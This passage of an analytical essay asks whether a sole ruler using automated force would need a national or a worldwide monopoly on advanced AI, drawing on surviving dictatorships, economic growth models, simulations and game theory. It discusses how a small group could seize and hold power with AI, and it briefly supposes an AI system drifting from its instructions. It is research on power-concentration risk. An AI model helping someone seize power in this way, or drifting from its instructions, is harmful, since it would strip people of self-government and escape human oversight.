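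The hardest blows to Turkmenistan's regime have been commercial. Russia used to buy most of the country's gas, but a pipeline explosion in April 2009 stopped those sales for the rest of the year. Turkmenistan blamed Russia's Gazprom, which no longer wanted so much gas at the agreed price. A new pipeline to China opened that December. Gazprom stopped buying altogether in 2016, and Turkmenistan cut off Iran in 2017 over unpaid bills, which left China as almost the only customer.

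These losses, along with lower gas prices, did roughly what sanctions are supposed to do. The government ended its long-standing supply of free gas, electricity and water to households, people queued for subsidised bread, and many left to work in Turkey, but no serious revolt followed. China still buys around 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year. A new route through Iran to Turkey opened in March 2025 but was to carry at most 1.3 billion that year, about 4 per cent as much. China could ruin the government by closing one pipeline, but it wants the gas and has shown no interest in who rules the country.

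The regime has also survived the death of its ruler. Saparmurat Niyazov, who renamed the months and put up a golden statue of himself, died suddenly in December 2006. The constitution made the speaker of parliament acting president, but officials had the speaker arrested. Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, the health minister and once Niyazov's dentist, took over, and in 2022 he passed the presidency to his son. Foreign governments dealt with each new leader much as they had with the last. Niyazov's officials needed a successor to protect their own positions, a reason that would not apply to machines.

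### Why did these rulers survive?

All three countries kept at least one important customer. China buys Turkmenistan's gas, owns Eritrea's main mine and supplies almost everything North Korea imports. These cases might seem to show that a buyer keeps an isolated ruler in power.

But rulers who fell also had buyers and patrons. Idi Amin had Libyan soldiers, Saddam Hussein smuggled oil through his neighbours, and Bashar al-Assad had Russia and Iran until they could no longer help. They lost power because a foreign or rebel army marched on the capital and their own forces couldn't or wouldn't stop it. Nobody has marched on Pyongyang since the Korean War, Ethiopia stopped short of Asmara, and nobody has wanted to invade Turkmenistan. Trade helped the rulers of these three countries pay their supporters, but the lack of a determined invader probably mattered more.

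When North Korea closed its border, the regime went without most of its trade for about two years. Kim stayed in power because no one was waiting to take advantage. Economic pressure weakens a regime, but someone still has to overthrow it. Outsiders have usually preferred a predictable dictator to the risk of refugees, civil war or loose weapons.

That preference can change quickly. Tanzania tolerated Amin for years until he attacked it. The preference also depends on what outsiders fear. A ruler with a growing force of armed machines might alarm neighbours far more than Turkmenistan does, and they might then see stability as the greater risk.

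### What the three cases can't show

Studying only three dictatorships that survived outside pressure guarantees that the pressure will look weak. If foreign governments put 20 dictators under heavy pressure and 17 fell, someone who studied only the other three would conclude that pressure never works.

The data on personalist regimes suggest how unusual such survivors are. If half of these regimes end within eight years, and the risk stays the same each year, then

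chance of lasting t years = 0.5^(t ÷ 8)

By this calculation, a regime has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 35 years, as those of Eritrea and Turkmenistan have. The real chance is higher, because a ruler who survives the early years becomes harder to remove. Even so, most personalist regimes fall much sooner. Many fell for domestic reasons, so the figure is little evidence of what foreigners achieved, but it does show that these three are not typical dictatorships.

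All three dictatorships also depend on many people. North Korea has more than a million soldiers, about one for every 20 inhabitants. Its officers could in principle turn on Kim, Eritrea's conscripts could refuse to serve, and Turkmenistan's security officials could pick a different president. Foreign pressure failed even though these rulers had supporters who could have broken with them. A sole ruler who relied on machines would have fewer such supporters, so sanctions that work through discontented supporters look even less promising.

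In another way, the three cases may make an automated regime look safer than it would be. A soldier with a rifle needs food, clothing and ammunition, and North Korea makes all of these at home, however badly. Kim could close the border for two years because his enforcers didn't depend on imported parts. The thousand patrol drones in the earlier example, which used nearly 2,200 batteries a year, might not have lasted that long. Poverty protected these rulers from a kind of embargo that could seriously hurt a more modern ruler.

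The three countries are poor, import most of their technology and have little influence over the world economy, so none of them resembles a country that leads in AI. Yet outsiders still failed to remove their rulers. A sole ruler of the United States or China would be much harder to isolate, because other countries depend on both for trade and technology. But Kim and Isaias have survived partly because foreigners could safely ignore how they rule, which would not be true of a dictator with the world's best AI.

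## Does one-person rule need a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, or only a national one?

North Korea's ruling family has kept power for almost 80 years without controlling anything beyond its borders. A sole ruler with automated force might likewise need only a national monopoly on advanced AI, which would leave foreign governments with AI of their own. The opposing view is that no such ruler could be safe while another country had comparable AI. A national monopoly in the leading country could also grow into a worldwide one.

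### The case that only a worldwide monopoly would do

1. An automated force is only as strong as its AI is in comparison with its opponents' AI.
2. While another state has comparable AI, it can defeat the ruler's machines or give the ruler's opponents equally good ones.
3. Given enough time, some state will have a reason to do so.
4. So the ruler is safe only if no other state has comparable AI.

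Cotra expects that every army will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other AI-run armies. In an article on whether a totalitarian regime could become permanent, 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past regimes to war, resistance at home and the deaths of dictators. It argues that a totalitarian world government would face no pressure from other states.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a further reason in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a book chapter from 2008. Totalitarian rule is unstable while freer countries exist, because they are usually visibly richer. Citizens want to leave, and later leaders lose faith in the system and begin to reform it, as Soviet leaders did in the 1980s. A regime that covered the whole world would face no such comparison. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years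 and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He worries that fear of climate change, pandemics or AI could push governments into policies that a totalitarian movement could exploit, such as widespread surveillance. The 80,000 Hours article's own rough estimate for stable totalitarianism over the next century is below 1 per cent. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of regime, and both are mostly guesswork.

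Automation weakens Caplan's argument, because a comparison with freer countries matters only if it changes the mind of somebody with power. In the Soviet Union, a whole class of officials had power. Under a sole ruler, only the ruler and perhaps an heir would have it, and a ruler can know that people in freer countries live better and not care. Automation doesn't weaken the military argument, because machines that fall ten years behind a neighbour's will lose to them whatever the ruler believes.

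The doubtful step is the claim that some state will eventually have a reason to act. This is very likely over a thousand years, but the record of foreign intervention suggests that often no state has such a reason within the 30 or 40 years that one person might rule.

### The case that a national monopoly is enough

1. At home, a ruler has to outmatch citizens, insurgents and rival companies, which are far weaker than a foreign state.
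2. A foreign government will remove the ruler only if it expects to gain more than the attempt would cost.
3. A ruler can keep the cost high, with good weapons or a strong ally, and the gain low, by leaving foreigners alone.
4. So a ruler can stay in power with sole control of advanced AI in one country.

Most long-lived dictators have survived in roughly this way, though with human enforcers. Norms against conquest also help them. 80,000 Hours notes that states have made almost no open attempts to conquer large territories in the past half-century, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests this may not last. It also suggests that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future is for someone to take over one very powerful country and stay in power.

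A national monopoly is hard to maintain, however, because people can reach foreign AI through a cable or a satellite link. A ruler who controlled every data centre in the country would still have to block that access. An opposition group with a smuggled satellite terminal could plan, write and hack with a model better than the ruler's. Drones have to cross the border physically, but Myanmar's rebels imported theirs for years during a civil war. A neighbouring state could therefore end the monopoly without invading, by giving the ruler's opponents AI accounts and drones.

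The losses a country would suffer in removing a foreign ruler also change over time. Suppose a neighbour would gain 10 from removing the ruler but lose 80 in the war, so it does nothing. If its machines improve while the ruler's don't, and the expected losses halve every five years, they will equal the gain after 15 years. After that, even the neighbour's mild dislike of the ruler will be enough to justify a war. A ruler content with one country would still have to keep up with foreign technology, or have nuclear weapons that kept an attacker's losses high whatever happened to the rest of the armed forces.

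### How a national monopoly could become a worldwide one

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside the question of whether other countries would use force to stop such a country. The argument can also be applied to a country under a sole ruler.

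1. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, larger economies will grow faster than smaller ones.
2. The country that leads in AI may come to produce more than half of the world's output.
3. A country with more than half of world output can outgrow all the others combined, provided that it keeps its technology from spreading to them.
4. A sole ruler of that country could force its companies to keep the technology at home.
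5. So a national monopoly in the leading country could become a worldwide one.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. People limit growth at present, because a rich country can build factories quickly but can't produce adults to work in them. If AI and robots did the work, a country could spend its output on more workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

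Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At every moment the growth rate equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.05, two economies that start at 1 and 0.5 develop like this:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
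| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

Both economies follow the same equation, and the larger one's lead grows only because it started ahead. The equation makes the larger economy's output infinite at t = 20, so it can describe only a period before energy, land or materials run short. For the leading economy to get far ahead of all others, output would have to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

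#### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

Countries that trade with one another grow as one economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded together, they would form the larger economy. With k at 0.05 and world output starting at 1, the American share would fall from 25 per cent to 10 per cent by t = 20. If the United States started with 60 per cent instead, its share would rise to 86 per cent by t = 30. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

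Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, because eight times the current American share of 25 per cent would exceed total world output. That ratio is now about 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. China could also pass the threshold if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

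The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow the rest of the world. That would be little help to someone who had just overthrown American democracy, because allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain might not want to stay in the ruler's bloc. If they left, the ruler would have only a quarter of world output and would have to reach the threshold for outgrowing the rest without them.

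#### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. A ruler who stopped trading would have to rediscover, for example, how ASML builds the machines that print the finest chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts output to a third everywhere, which would leave each country's share unchanged. If the economy doubled every year, it would recover from that loss in about 19 months. A ruler could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved the country's lead.

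The answer depends on whether both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose a country with 60 per cent of world output relies on foreign chip factories and loses four-fifths of its output, while other countries lose half of theirs. Its share of world output drops to 37.5 per cent, and the others are on course to outgrow it. Foreign companies that could stop selling chips and parts would therefore matter even to the ruler of the largest economy, at least until that economy could replace them.

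#### Diffusion

Countries and companies that are behind can copy technology instead of inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and DeepSeek built its R1 model with training methods that American companies had developed. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection and lists ways that knowledge leaks. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A rival can train its own model on the answers of any model it can pay to use. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

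Trade would spread the technology further. German workers might follow instructions from American AI to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots, and the ones they built, would be in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if it has a large lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are there.

A government could ban such sales, but a ban would make its own companies poorer and cut off friendly democracies, and Davidson thinks many Americans would resist it. A coup could remove that resistance. A small group that had seized power would be more likely to want dominance for its own sake. With obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, it could block sales that companies would otherwise compete to make.

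A ruler's determination doesn't fully answer the objection, though. An export ban doesn't stop theft, and it cuts the ruler off from foreign factories, workers and raw materials, without which the leading country may never pass 50 per cent. Selling AI abroad speeds the country's growth but spreads the technology. Davidson mentions possible ways out, such as buying up factories abroad or instructing AI systems not to help foreigners copy them, but foreign governments could seize the factories.

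#### Making the lead permanent

A country that had outgrown the others would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. Davidson argues that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage. If every country took a share in proportion to its economy, the leader would keep its advantage but not increase it. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 per cent of world output might get over 90 per cent of the solar system's resources.

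The United States is well placed for such a race. In November 2026 Forethought released an interview in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discuss why SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They also consider how rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build space weapons that could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents but to hold back from using them, an expectation that would be much less reassuring if one person could order their use.

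### Do early leads last?

Davidson leaves open how fast technology would spread. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, tests a wide range of answers by simulating two competing blocs over 20 years. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts three, six, 12 or 24 months, and the model then follows the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The central equation is, in simplified form:

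change in technology gap = head start + λ × technology gap + β × gap in use

If λ is negative, copying closes the technology gap. If λ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens on its own, a case Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The number β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it.

In 4,000 runs with randomly chosen values, the early lead tended to fade in 20 to 24 per cent, depending on how long the head start was and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the leader kept a much smaller, unstable advantage, averaging about 30 per cent. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded.

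These percentages depend heavily on the values that Sytsma allowed. λ was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs had an intelligence explosion from the start. These runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. About 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those without one. The early lead faded in more than half of the runs without an intelligence explosion.

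In the model, therefore, whether a lead lasts depends on how much the follower can copy. The highest value of λ assumes that the leader's AI makes software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower has copied what it can. Nobody has evidence for that quarter. It might be higher if a ruler could seal off the country's laboratories, and it would be lower if the follower had good spies.

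The follower can do more if it acts early. Sytsma simulated a policy in which the follower denies the leader advanced chips and obstructs its hardware growth, starting when the leader's income is already five times the follower's. At medium strength, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in about 68 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 6 per cent of those with one. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, so foreign governments would have years in which they could still use force. The model leaves out military action, alliances and politics, and Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

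### One estimate of the odds

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in late November 2026, the pseudonymous author nonplus estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, scenarios that meet them contribute about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The estimates combine the author's instincts with a simple model whose inputs are also instincts, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them.

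Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Davidson's arithmetic gives another reason why companies would find it harder. Suppose a company owned $1 trillion of factories and machines that could build copies of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson originally estimated that doubling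 would take about a year, but later came to think faster doubling was more plausible. Throughout this time, the company would also need to keep its lead in AI and its government's permission.

The 23 per cent figure from nonplus is the chance of control over everybody's future, which is much harder to achieve than control of one country. If a national monopoly is enough to rule a country, the chance that somebody somewhere rules one with machines must be larger, but we can't tell from this figure how much larger.

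### Three rulers

A ruler of the leading AI power would start with a strong national monopoly but not a worldwide one. If someone took over the United States today, Chinese developers would be some months behind, and a gap of that size matters little unless progress becomes very fast. No foreign army could remove the ruler, so staying in power would not require a worldwide monopoly. But this ruler would also be the one most able to seek a worldwide monopoly and most likely to frighten other governments into stopping the attempt. A ruler who wanted only to stay in power might do better to let the technology spread and reassure other governments, while one who feared that China would eventually overtake the United States might see dominance as the only safe choice.

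A middle power's difficulty is that somebody else controls the AI. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies can't build frontier systems and will have to rent them from abroad. The United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of its federal government's operations within two years. Its largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law.

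A supplier's government can cut off rented AI even when it is not trying to restrain a dictator. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer. Access returned on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. The shutdown would also have stopped the work of any police force that had replaced its officers with agents running on those models.

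Yet a ruler could benefit from foreign suppliers. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest protection against coups. Byzantine emperors relied on Scandinavians, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreigners to put down revolts. Foreign engineers would protect a ruler against domestic plots in the same way, but they would answer partly to their own government. A middle-power ruler would therefore want several countries to compete to supply AI, so that the ruler could play an American supplier against a Chinese one, for example. Such a ruler would have more to fear than most from a worldwide monopoly held by someone else, because staying in power would depend on the sole supplier's consent.

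In a small, poor state, a ruler could easily get a national monopoly on advanced AI, because hardly anyone else there would own advanced chips. The ruler's machines might control unarmed citizens but could not stop a richer neighbour, so the ruler would depend on a patron state or on foreigners' indifference. Foreigners would leave the ruler alone only while the small benefit of removal was not worth the trouble. If one country ever outgrew the rest, it could depose such a ruler as easily as it now sends a diplomatic protest, and its own government alone would decide whether to do so.

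### A cartel of rulers

Several sole rulers could agree to protect one another. They would cut off foreign dissidents' access to their AI, send machines to help any member in trouble, and refuse to arm each other's opponents. If the group included every country with frontier AI, it would have a worldwide monopoly that no single member had. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a similar arrangement, in which three totalitarian superstates fight constantly but none ever wins. With no free country left for people to compare their own with, the instability that Caplan describes would largely disappear, even without a world government.

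Monarchs tried this in 1815, when the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance, partly to suppress revolution. Austrian troops crushed a revolt in Naples in 1821, and a Russian army helped Austria defeat the Hungarians in 1849. Five years later, when Russia was at war with Britain and France in Crimea, Austria sided with Russia's enemies, although it didn't fight. A more recent, narrower example is Bahrain, whose royal family faced mass protests in March 2011. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to help it, and the family still rules.

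Game theory suggests when such an agreement would hold. Suppose a ruler receives c each year by cooperating. A ruler who betrays the others gets T in the year of the betrayal, and then d each year once they retaliate. Let δ be the weight that the ruler gives to next year compared with this year. Cooperation is the better choice if

δ ≥ (T − c) ÷ (T − d)

With c at 3, T at 5 and d at 1, the ruler has to care at least half as much about next year as about this one, which is not demanding. If one member grows so strong that retaliation barely hurts it, raising d to 2.9, its ruler has to care at least 95 per cent as much about next year as about this one, and an ageing dictator may not. If betrayal would destroy the other members, making d larger than c, even a very patient ruler would have reason to break the agreement.

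A cartel is therefore most stable when its members are equal, but under Davidson's growth equation they would not stay equal. Davidson describes a related problem, in which 100 people start with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. A national government can forbid part of its economy to break away, and a sole ruler could do so more easily than most, but nobody could forbid a cartel's members to break away.

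Davidson suggests that a shared ideology, or AI that made promises binding, could hold a bloc together. Dictators who agree on nothing except staying in power lack a shared ideology. Binding promises would require each of them to accept limits on the machines they use to defend against the others and control their own people. The bloc would also have to include both the United States and China. One elected government with equally good AI could still shelter dissidents and arm rebels from every member country at once.

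### How long does the ruler have to last?

Seizing a country does not require a worldwide or national monopoly on advanced AI, because plotters need an advantage for only a few days. A foreign government with equally good AI could warn the intended victims or help them defend their networks, but it could just as easily help the plotters. The plotters would be much more likely to succeed if they alone had access to the best AI in the country, and nothing other countries have would necessarily stop them.

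A ruler would probably need a national monopoly on armed AI to hold the country for a lifetime. Foreigners would also need a reason to stay away, such as the country's nuclear weapons, its patron, its size or their own lack of interest. A worldwide monopoly would make the ruler safer, but trying to get one could provoke the foreign attack that the ruler wanted to avoid.

Holding it indefinitely is different because small risks accumulate. If a regime has the same chance of falling to foreigners every year, its chance of surviving is:

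| Chance of falling in any one year | After 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A ruler could tolerate a 1 per cent annual risk of foreign overthrow for one lifetime, but at that rate a regime kept in power by machines would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. To last that long, it would have to make foreign overthrow almost impossible, and the most obvious way to do that is to eliminate every comparable foreign power.

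One-person rule may not need a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. If future weapons favour the defender, so that even a weak state can make conquest ruinous, many rulers could each be secure within their own borders, and a national monopoly could be enough forever. If they favour the attacker, the leading power could conquer everyone else, and national monopolies would survive only where that power allowed them to. Current evidence doesn't settle which is more likely. Cheap drones have helped attackers at some times and defenders at others, and whether AI could find hidden missiles is still disputed.

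Even a worldwide monopoly would not remove dangers from inside. Engineers could turn against the ruler, an heir could change course, and an AI system told to preserve the regime could slowly drift from its instructions or fail. If these dangers together gave the regime a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only 37 per cent.
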